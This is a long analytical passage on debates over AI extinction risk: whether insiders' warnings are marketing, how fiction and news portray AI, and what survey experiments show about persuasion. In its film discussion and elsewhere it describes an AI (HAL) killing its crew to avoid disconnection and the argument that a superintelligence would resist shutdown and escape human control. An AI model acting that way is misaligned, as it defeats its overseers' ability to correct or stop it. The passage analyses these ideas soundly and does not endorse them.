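Alexander also points to people with no company to promote. The 2024 wave of Grace's survey, now published by AI Impacts, covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Others risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to assess. He had been at Anthropic for only about four months, and Karpf (2026) predicted in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that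 he would have another well-paid AI safety job within a week.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. A company that talked about catastrophe to bring in strict rules should have welcomed the bill. This doesn't refute Stoller's complaint, because a company can fight one set of rules while hoping to write another. Karpf goes further and says that rationalists in general want the industry to regulate itself. Yudkowsky doesn't fit this description well, since he has called for a treaty that would permit military strikes on data centres.

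Alexander calls all the corporate stories "clearly false". He is right that executives such as Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell AI, because Amodei can't have been advertising in 2013 a company he founded in 2021. But the dates don't refute Seymour's argument, which is about why the warnings do so little harm to business. Suppose 20 founders look for money, and the five who sincerely believe that AI could end the world raise it more easily because their product sounds more important. After a few years, most of the surviving companies may have founders who fear AI, even though nobody lied. None of these critics shows that investors favor such founders.

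Private documents would be the best evidence for or against the marketing explanation. A memo in which an executive dismissed the risk but advised colleagues to stress it to investors would strongly support that explanation. The 2013 discussion and Hedley's presentation to executives count against it, because neither was addressed to customers.

### Sceptics with something to lose

Sceptics also have money and careers at stake. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's figure, and Andreessen invests in technology companies that strict rules could hurt. Zitron charges $70 a year for a newsletter whose readers presumably like to hear that the industry is a bubble, and Bode's article opens with a request for paid subscriptions. Concerned people outside the companies also have a stake, since a career in AI safety depends on there being a danger.

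The test of dates helps defend LeCun much as it does Amodei. In 2023, before he founded his present company, LeCun already rejected the idea that clever machines would dominate people, though he was then working for Meta, which also builds AI. The test of sacrifice hardly applies to sceptics, because they can say that an AI company's products are safe without resigning from it. The lack of such resignations is therefore no evidence that they are insincere.

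### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if Yudkowsky believes in AI catastrophe only because he read too much science fiction and longed for immortality, an AI might still kill everyone. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Farrell thinks the industry's visions may be quite wrong, but suggests that these strange hopes may have led people to build AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative to fund. Farrell compares them to Calvinists' fear of damnation, which Max Weber argued helped to create modern capitalism.

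Why someone holds a belief matters when we have to take their word for it. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then hears an insider's warning. If such insiders would give the warning 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should move to 40%. If their friends and employers would lead them to give it 50% of the time even without any danger, the listener should move only to about 12%. If religion, ideology or money fully explained the warning, insiders would give it equally often in both cases, and the listener should ignore it and stay at 10% rather than go lower.

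An outsider can examine Coxon's argument that a superintelligence would escape human control without knowing anything about him. His claim that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly is harder for outsiders to judge because it relies on what he witnessed there. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, raised the right questions about this testimony by asking for harder evidence of what Coxon had seen and pointing out that he had worked at Anthropic only briefly.

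The number of worried insiders can also mislead. Karpf accepts that they are sincere but says that they have all talked themselves into the same conclusions. Agreement among a hundred researchers is strong evidence if each became worried by studying the problem alone, but much weaker evidence if they read the same essays and then hired one another. Agreement among a hundred sceptics is similarly weak evidence if they dismiss the danger because it sounds like *The Terminator*, since it would sound like that whether or not it was real.

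## What fiction and news say about AI

Critics often blame films such as *The Terminator* for public fear of AI, and Bode blames the news. We can find out what the stories and articles contain before asking whether they change anyone's mind.

### How researchers count themes

Researchers use content analysis to turn a large body of stories or articles into counts. They choose the works, called a corpus, and define a set of categories. Two people then sort the same sample independently. If they agree far more often than they would by chance, the definitions are clear enough to use on the rest. Sorting thousands of articles by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it and check its answers against the sample sorted by people.

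The results of studies of AI news coverage depend heavily on what researchers decide to count. For example, an article about a program that finds tumours in scans might include one paragraph on patients' privacy. A researcher who codes the overall tone would correctly call the article positive, while one who codes any mention of risk would correctly count it as an article about risk.

Article counts also don't measure how many people read each piece. If 93 of 100 articles about AI deal with jobs, scams and new products and have 1,000 readers each, while the other seven deal with extinction and have 20,000 readers each, then extinction accounts for 7% of the articles but 60% of the reading. A column also counts as a mention of extinction whether it endorses or ridicules the idea that AI will kill everyone.

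### Four hopes and four fears

In the best-known analysis of stories about AI, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The table gives a well-known film for each pair.

| Hope | Fear | A film with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *RoboCop* (1987): a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine, and he has to recover his memories |
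| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: having no purpose | *WALL-E* (2008): machines do everything for people, who can barely stand up |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil our desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on us | *The Terminator* (1984): a computer network built for defence starts a nuclear war against humanity |

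Cave and Dihal think each hope depends on people controlling the machines, and becomes the matching fear when they lose that control. People concerned about AI catastrophe would recognise this idea, although only the last of the four fears is plainly about such a catastrophe.

The analysis is better evidence of the range of themes in stories about AI than of how common each theme is, because nobody has a complete list of these stories from which to draw a random sample. The equal number of hopes and fears in the scheme, four of each, doesn't show that writers express hope as often as fear.

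For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal then asked a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about the eight themes. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending it, caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, did not. People who hear that AI will bring military power, for example, may imagine being its target.

About a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition. Many also felt unable to influence how AI develops, because companies or governments would decide. The survey can't show where these reactions came from, since a person can dislike the idea of an uprising on first hearing it, without having seen a film about one.

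### Film machines and the argument for AI risk

Gates's argument is about a system with a slightly wrong goal and a reason to resist being switched off. The system does not need a body, hatred or consciousness. Famous fictional machines usually have at least one of these, but parts of their stories come close to the argument.

| Work | Body | What sets the machines against people | What resembles the argument |
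|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by Karel Čapek | Human in appearance, made of artificial flesh | A scientist alters them, and they come to hate their masters | A company goes on selling robots, and governments arm them |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | None, apart from the spaceship it runs | The crew plan to disconnect it | It kills to protect its mission |
| *The Terminator* | Metal skeletons under living tissue | The network decides that all humans are a threat | Its makers gave it control of weapons |
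| *Her* | None, only a voice | Nothing does | It improves itself until people can't follow its thinking |

HAL, the computer in *2001*, is the fictional AI closest to what people worried about AI catastrophe fear. It reads the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, then kills most of the crew and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. The survivor climbs into its memory bank and disconnects it by hand. People worried about catastrophe doubt that anyone could do that to a superintelligence, because it would anticipate the attempt.

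*The Terminator* differs more from the argument for AI risk. A soldier from the future explains that the computer network Skynet "got smart" and decided humanity's fate in a microsecond, and in the 1991 sequel it becomes self-aware at a specific minute one night. The argument doesn't require such an awakening. An AI could acquire the wrong aim gradually in training, and it would be just as dangerous even if it felt nothing.

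In the film, people also fight the machines for decades and win. A story needs a hero with a chance. The argument is bleaker, because an AI that planned better than all its opponents would leave no resistance.

*R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Its robots rebel out of hatred, which plays no part in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The human characters are more relevant, because the managers see the danger but orders keep coming in. Vinge later made the same point when he claimed that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent.

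*Her* may be the best picture of a singularity in popular film, though it has no catastrophe. The operating system talks to thousands of people at once, outgrows them within months and leaves. Nobody could have stopped it, and people survive only because it wishes them no harm and has no use for anything they need. People concerned about AI catastrophe would ask why anyone should expect the same of a real system.

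These differences also make polls harder to interpret. A respondent who tells YouGov that AI may end the human race could be imagining an army of robots or a misaligned program in a data centre, and the result doesn't show which.

### News before and after ChatGPT

The standard history of AI in the news is Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's analysis of the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They found that discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises their results as showing that worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs grew in the later years. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education also grew, so the growth in worry alone is poor evidence that the newspaper was turning against AI.

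The *New York Times* is also a single newspaper with educated readers, and it was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, according to Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024). Their paper, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, instead uses articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

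Another team looked for reported harms in two larger studies. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4o, a language model, to summarise every negative effect of AI reported in articles from 27 countries and to sort the summaries into categories. They repeated this with a different set of categories for six of those countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used the largest corpus in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). They used software to group words that people use in similar ways, then interviewed AI professionals about the resulting topics.

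| Study | Corpus | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, June 2022–May 2023 | Language of danger in sentences about AI | In 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | The same | Any mention of AGI | In about 1.9% of articles, before and after |
| Allaham and colleagues (27 countries) | 42,853 articles, January 2022–October 2024 | Existential risk | In 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that report harms |
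| Allaham and colleagues (six countries) | 31,252 articles, the same months | "AI system safety, failures and limitations" | In 14% to 21% of articles that report harms, depending on the country |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles, January 2018–June 2024, and 1.39 million tweets | Topics | Existential risk, dystopia and science fiction are among them, with no share of coverage |

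The 7.2% figure is the most direct measure of how much news concerns catastrophe, but it is probably too high. It is a share of only the articles that report some harm, and the share of all 42,853 articles about AI is under 3%. It also includes articles that mention extinction in just one sentence.

GPT-4o applied the label too freely as well. When two people sorted a sample of 1,060 harms, they called 38 of them existential. The model found 36 of those but put about 12 others in the same category. If it made errors at that rate throughout, the true figure would be nearer 6% of articles that report harms. (The instructions printed in the paper define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying error. The model could hardly have found 36 of the 38 by following that definition, so either the error is only in the printed version or the model went by the category's name.)

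Far more articles dealt with other harms. Of those reporting harms, 50.6% mentioned what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks, such as lost jobs, deception and interference in elections, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as bias and breaches of privacy. These figures don't support the general claim, often made by critics who stress present harms, that talk of extinction crowds those harms out. The claim has some force for environmental harm, which only 1.9% of the articles mentioned, about a quarter of the share that mentioned existential risk.

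### Why the counts disagree

The two studies by Allaham's team used articles from the same database and the same months. The category that includes rogue AI is two or three times as common in one study as in the other because they define it differently. The six-country study has no separate category for existential risk, and its AI safety category includes both machines that pursue their own goals and chatbots that simply work badly. In the United States, 20% of articles reporting harms fell into this broad category. The global study's narrower category covered 6.7% of such articles in North America.

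The rise in the language of danger is also easy to misread. Ryazanov and colleagues counted words associated with theft, arrests and weapons as well as with risk, so an article about police using AI to catch a thief could count. They read 400 of the sentences to see what part AI played. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those from after. Much of the growth came from coverage of fraud, cheating and abuse.

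The share of sentences containing vague threats, such as "AI risks" with no description of what might happen, also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. Some readers may take such phrases to mean scams, others extinction.

AGI is a better indicator of interest in the singularity, and its share of coverage did not change. But the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, because sites published more than six times as much about AI as before. Someone who read only news about AI would have met the idea as often as ever. Someone who read whatever was on the front page would have met it far more often. (Google, which the researchers used to find the articles, may favour recent ones, so part of the increase may not be real.)

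Anthis and colleagues' method shows which ideas people mention together, but it can't establish how common the theme is. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic of existential risk included "destroy", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia", so hopeful and fearful people were using the same vocabulary. In newspapers, "doomsday" was associated with campaigns against autonomous weapons, a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

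The team also held 57 interviews in 2021 and 2023. Professionals who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. One software engineer said that he stopped paying attention completely at words like "catastrophic". The researchers suggest, though they didn't measure it, that warnings may lose their details as they spread, so that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", and that the shorter message may attract investors. That would help explain how Yudkowsky's warnings drew Altman into the field.

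### Who gets quoted

Journalists writing about AI rely heavily on the industry for stories and sources. In a 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). Another study, summarised by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space British and American media gave to AI scholars. Only 6% of the experts were women.

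ChatGPT seems to have increased this reliance on powerful people. After its release, words for leaders, such as "CEO" and "president", rose by about 70% as a share of the language around AI. In 12,000 articles from 2025, Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of the industry's leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Carma sells media monitoring, and its figures measure how much attention each man received, not what the articles said about him.

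Industry sources sometimes make coverage more positive. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But Altman and Musk have both warned that AI could end humanity. The researcher Felix Simon, cited in SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, thinks journalists tend to accept developers' claims at face value. If he is right, they will repeat these warnings as readily as they repeat optimistic claims.

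### Countries and political leanings

News coverage differs little between regions. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles reporting harms in both Europe and the Middle East and in 6.7% of those in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Societal risks were the most common kind in every region.

Even these differences may reflect the choice of outlets. More than nine in ten of the Middle Eastern articles came from Israel, and in the six-country study the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli articles that reported harms. Allaham and colleagues also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls and collected only articles in English, which aren't what most people in countries such as Bulgaria and Japan read.

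*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, reviews research that found American articles on generative AI more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of specialised and local outlets. According to another study it cites, Canada's mainstream media avoid controversies about AI, which the country treats as a national success. In Denmark, researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in companies and rated 47% positive and 32% neutral (Constructive Institute, *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025*, 2026). Business news might be positive about AI anywhere, so this is weak evidence that Danes are unusually positive about it.

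The outlets' politics may matter more than their location. Worldwide, 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning outlets. Similarly, in the six-country study's examples, right-leaning American outlets writing about AI safety raised the annihilation of humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about guardrails that users could easily break. In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets reached 23.1%, but the sample included very few such articles, and 3 out of 13 would give that percentage.

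This pattern doesn't explain why fear of extinction later rose among American liberals but not conservatives. If partisan news had caused this, we would expect outlets on the left to have stressed extinction more, but up to October 2024 they stressed it less.

### Does the press mainly spread doom?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls the panic over AI far more extreme than the earlier one over social media, and criticises the press for its part in the AI panic. Most articles about AI reported no harms, and more than nine in ten of those that did made no mention of existential risk, so the criticism is wrong if it means that most news about AI is about catastrophe.

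The opposite charge, that the press mostly advertises AI, is also too simple. The British study from 2018 supports it, but *Disappointment or hype?* found a cautious tone and more attention to present effects than to speculative futures. The two studies covered different countries, years and kinds of newspaper. They also measured different things, and a newspaper can report a company's announcement while being cautious about it.

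A weaker version of Freethink's complaint, that dramatic comparisons may stay with readers even if they are rare, is harder to dismiss. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers in one study commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. A newspaper could raise the possibility of extinction in a line or two by quoting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence open letter.

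The counts are also getting old. The largest ones stop in 2024, two years before the public warnings of September 2026. A month like that could contain more articles about extinction than the about 1,200 that Allaham and colleagues found across almost three years.

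## What experiments show about stories, articles and talks

We can't tell from how often the news mentions extinction whether reading about it makes anyone expect it. It's also hard to tell by comparing people who read and watch a lot about dangerous machines with people who don't, because those who choose frightening stories may have been worried to begin with.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people love science fiction, and half of these fans fear AI, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Films might have caused the difference, but worried people might also seek out such films, or an interest in technology might lead people to both science fiction and essays on AI risk. A survey would give the same results in all three cases. If a researcher instead tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they watch a comedy or a film about a robot uprising, the two audiences will contain roughly equal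 shares of science fiction fans, people already worried about AI, and engineers. If the audience for the robot film is then clearly more afraid, the film is the reason.

Few researchers have used random assignment like this to study attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on the subject. Only 12.4% of them (about 31) used survey experiments, which usually show different material to random groups of respondents. AGI was almost absent from the empirical studies.

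### Headlines about catastrophe

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the largest experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants from the platform Prolific, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

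Each participant read either five news headlines with the articles' opening lines, or nothing. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's described present harms, and another's praised what AI can do. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. In May they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

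| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
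| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

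Reading about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI is capable of causing one. The effect appeared in both experiments that asked about capability, but it was small. An average rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one step while the rest do not move.

It is less clear which belief changed. The capability question mixes "will cause" with "could cause". Hoes and Gilardi noticed this flaw after the first experiment and then asked about likelihood separately, but the regression results they discuss for likelihood and impact cover only present harms. Their best evidence is therefore that headlines change what people think AI could do. As with Quinnipiac's poll question, this doesn't necessarily mean that people think a catastrophe is likely.

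### The claim that talk of extinction distracts

The experiments mainly tested a common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present risks. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. If they are right about ordinary readers, people who have just read about catastrophe should care less about bias or misinformation.

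Six of the seven results on present harms in the table are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in May in how significant people thought present harms would be, which only just missed statistical significance after the correction. The June experiment measured this rating again with more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category, and it rose by 0.11. Judging from the reported significance level, the June result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

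The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond the three ratings, none of which measured worry. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is hard to take literally if catastrophe includes extinction. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to express the difference.

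The complaint also has a second version, about institutions, which rating scales can't test. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings and uses four on extinction has only six left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

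The institutional claim still needs support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. The first step may reverse cause and effect, since ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the faster development could then have made people talk about extinction. The second step doesn't necessarily follow, because a company with more money and publicity also has more reason to fear a scandal over its existing products. Researchers would need records of hearings, grants and staff time from before and after the warnings, preferably from several countries, to settle the matter.

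A ranking would be a better test even for individuals, because a person can put only one item first. The Zurich experiments included rankings and a petition, but in the article Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the three ratings.

### Killer robots and frightening pictures

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons reply that the phrase exploits fears that come from films. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the website Good Authority. They used the phrase in only some versions of the survey. They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about the weapons, so that they would have films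 in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, but only the keenest fans were more opposed when the questions about films came first.

The finding that fans were more opposed is a correlation, because nobody assigned them their viewing habits. But whether they thought about films first was random, so the reminder probably did influence them. The group of fans must have been small, though. If one respondent in ten was a serious fan, the comparison involved about 50 people on each side.

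Carpenter and Young suspect that films have little influence on most people's views of such weapons, since few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears. That seems likely, but the experiment tests only the effect of a reminder. If nearly everyone had absorbed the image of the Terminator years before, it could have affected both halves of the sample equally, and changing the order of the questions would not reveal that influence.

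*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that tested words and pictures together on 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. People were also randomly and separately assigned to see one of three sets of pictures or none: virtual assistants (Siri and an Amazon speaker), two friendly household robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series).

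The researchers asked people about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and scored their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.41 after the alarming one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and alarming statements, 0.17 standard deviations, was larger than chance would easily produce. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful statement would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the statements had no effect.

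Pictures alone made no significant difference, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful statement and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI needed the text to interpret the pictures.

The gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each. Even if neither words nor pictures mattered, we would expect the highest and lowest groups to differ by about 0.3 points by chance. Still, they were the two combinations one would have guessed, and the researchers' test for a combined effect was statistically significant.

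None of this measures belief in catastrophe. Someone may believe that AI could end humanity and still want the government to fund AI research, perhaps to make it safer.

### Watching films over months, and watching one film

The same researchers interviewed 1,205 members of their panel again in September and October 2020. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that how often people watched science fiction in March did not by itself predict any change in their support for AI. But people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive, on the same 0-to-4 scale, than similar people who rarely did.

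This is stronger evidence than a single survey because it compares people who began with the same level of support. But it is still a correlation, and someone who follows technology news may also have a job in which AI became useful that summer. Watching science fiction tended to go with growing support among people who also followed technology news, and with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends and family. Patterns like these are easy to explain afterwards, so other researchers should look for them in a new sample before anyone relies on them.

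In March, the researchers had also asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet. Some 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. People who mentioned dangers of any kind supported AI less than others did, but people who mentioned science fiction did not. Regular viewers were also no more likely than others to mention dangers. Neither result fits the view of critics who blame *The Terminator* for public fear.

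Few experimenters have shown people an entire film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who claims to have built a time machine. They analysed the answers of 56 students, who filled in one questionnaire straight after the film and another about two weeks later.

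Students who had seen the robot film reported a clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people than the other group did, by a full point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher than the other group's at first and 0.12 points higher later, differences that chance could easily explain. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect of half a point.

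Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own lives, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to use them. But the researchers randomly assigned only the films, so the links between these answers are correlations. Students who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have answered every question favourably. The evidence is firmer that a film can give people a lasting picture of a machine without changing whether they want it. A film about an uprising might similarly leave people with a vivid idea of a catastrophe that they still consider unlikely, but the experiment did not test this because *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film.

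### Messages for a campaign

Campaigners want to know whether talking about extinction makes people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random. They picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to act. Each respondent saw a given message three or four times on average, alongside different messages. A message scored zero if people picked it equally often as the most and the least motivating.

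Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score. The researchers report that it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners, is therefore not quite right to describe it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

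The method forces people to choose, which is useful because respondents who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. But it measures only which message wins. In a hypothetical example, a message about jobs would persuade 60% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction 55%. If most people found the extinction message slightly weaker, it could come last by a wide margin and still get nearly as many signatures. Revealing this would require an experiment that showed each message to a separate group and counted the signatures. The test also didn't measure whether any message changed what people believed.

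Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that leaving it out raised the theme's average to zero. A stronger sentence about extinction might also have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people reject reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their results count somewhat against the first, since messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about mass death, did better than messages about existential risk. A simpler explanation is that people in the Zurich experiments thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, and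 it is reasonable to act on the more likely danger.

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations have a stake in the subject, because they carried out the work to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. They also wrote the messages. But they count themselves among the people whom warnings of extinction moved to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. They hope that rules introduced after harm to children, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, would later help to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, attention to present harms could help the people worried about extinction, whereas critics usually fear that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms.

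### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Yudkowsky in 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone will die. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took audience questions for 13 minutes.

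In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

Much of this 20-point rise in the median comes from the form of the question. People chose among seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people near the middle can move the median from one range to the next by changing their answers. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice.

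| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. Newcomers may have changed their views most because more of what they heard was new to them. That would fit with the sceptical forecasters who had already spent months on the subject and hardly changed their estimates after weeks of argument. The fall among experts comes from just two people and could easily be due to chance.

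The comparison is flawed, however, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose estimate had just risen sharply might feel in hindsight that they had known little, while someone who had heard nothing persuasive might feel that they had known it all already. This could produce part of the pattern even if earlier knowledge made no difference. Asking people as they arrived would have avoided the problem.

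The audience was also self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence calling the risk of extinction a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same sentence, though only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates. The 70% figure therefore describes people who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title, and does not represent the views of Harvard or of educated Americans.

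Self-selection doesn't explain the change during the evening, because the same people answered twice. But without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just applauded a speaker may shade their answers towards the speaker's view, even in an anonymous poll. Some may have understood the question better the second time, and noticed that it asked them to assume nobody would restrain the companies. Forty people answered only the first survey, some perhaps because they were unimpressed and left early. If their estimates had fallen by an average of five points, the average rise for everyone who took that survey would have been about three points instead of six.

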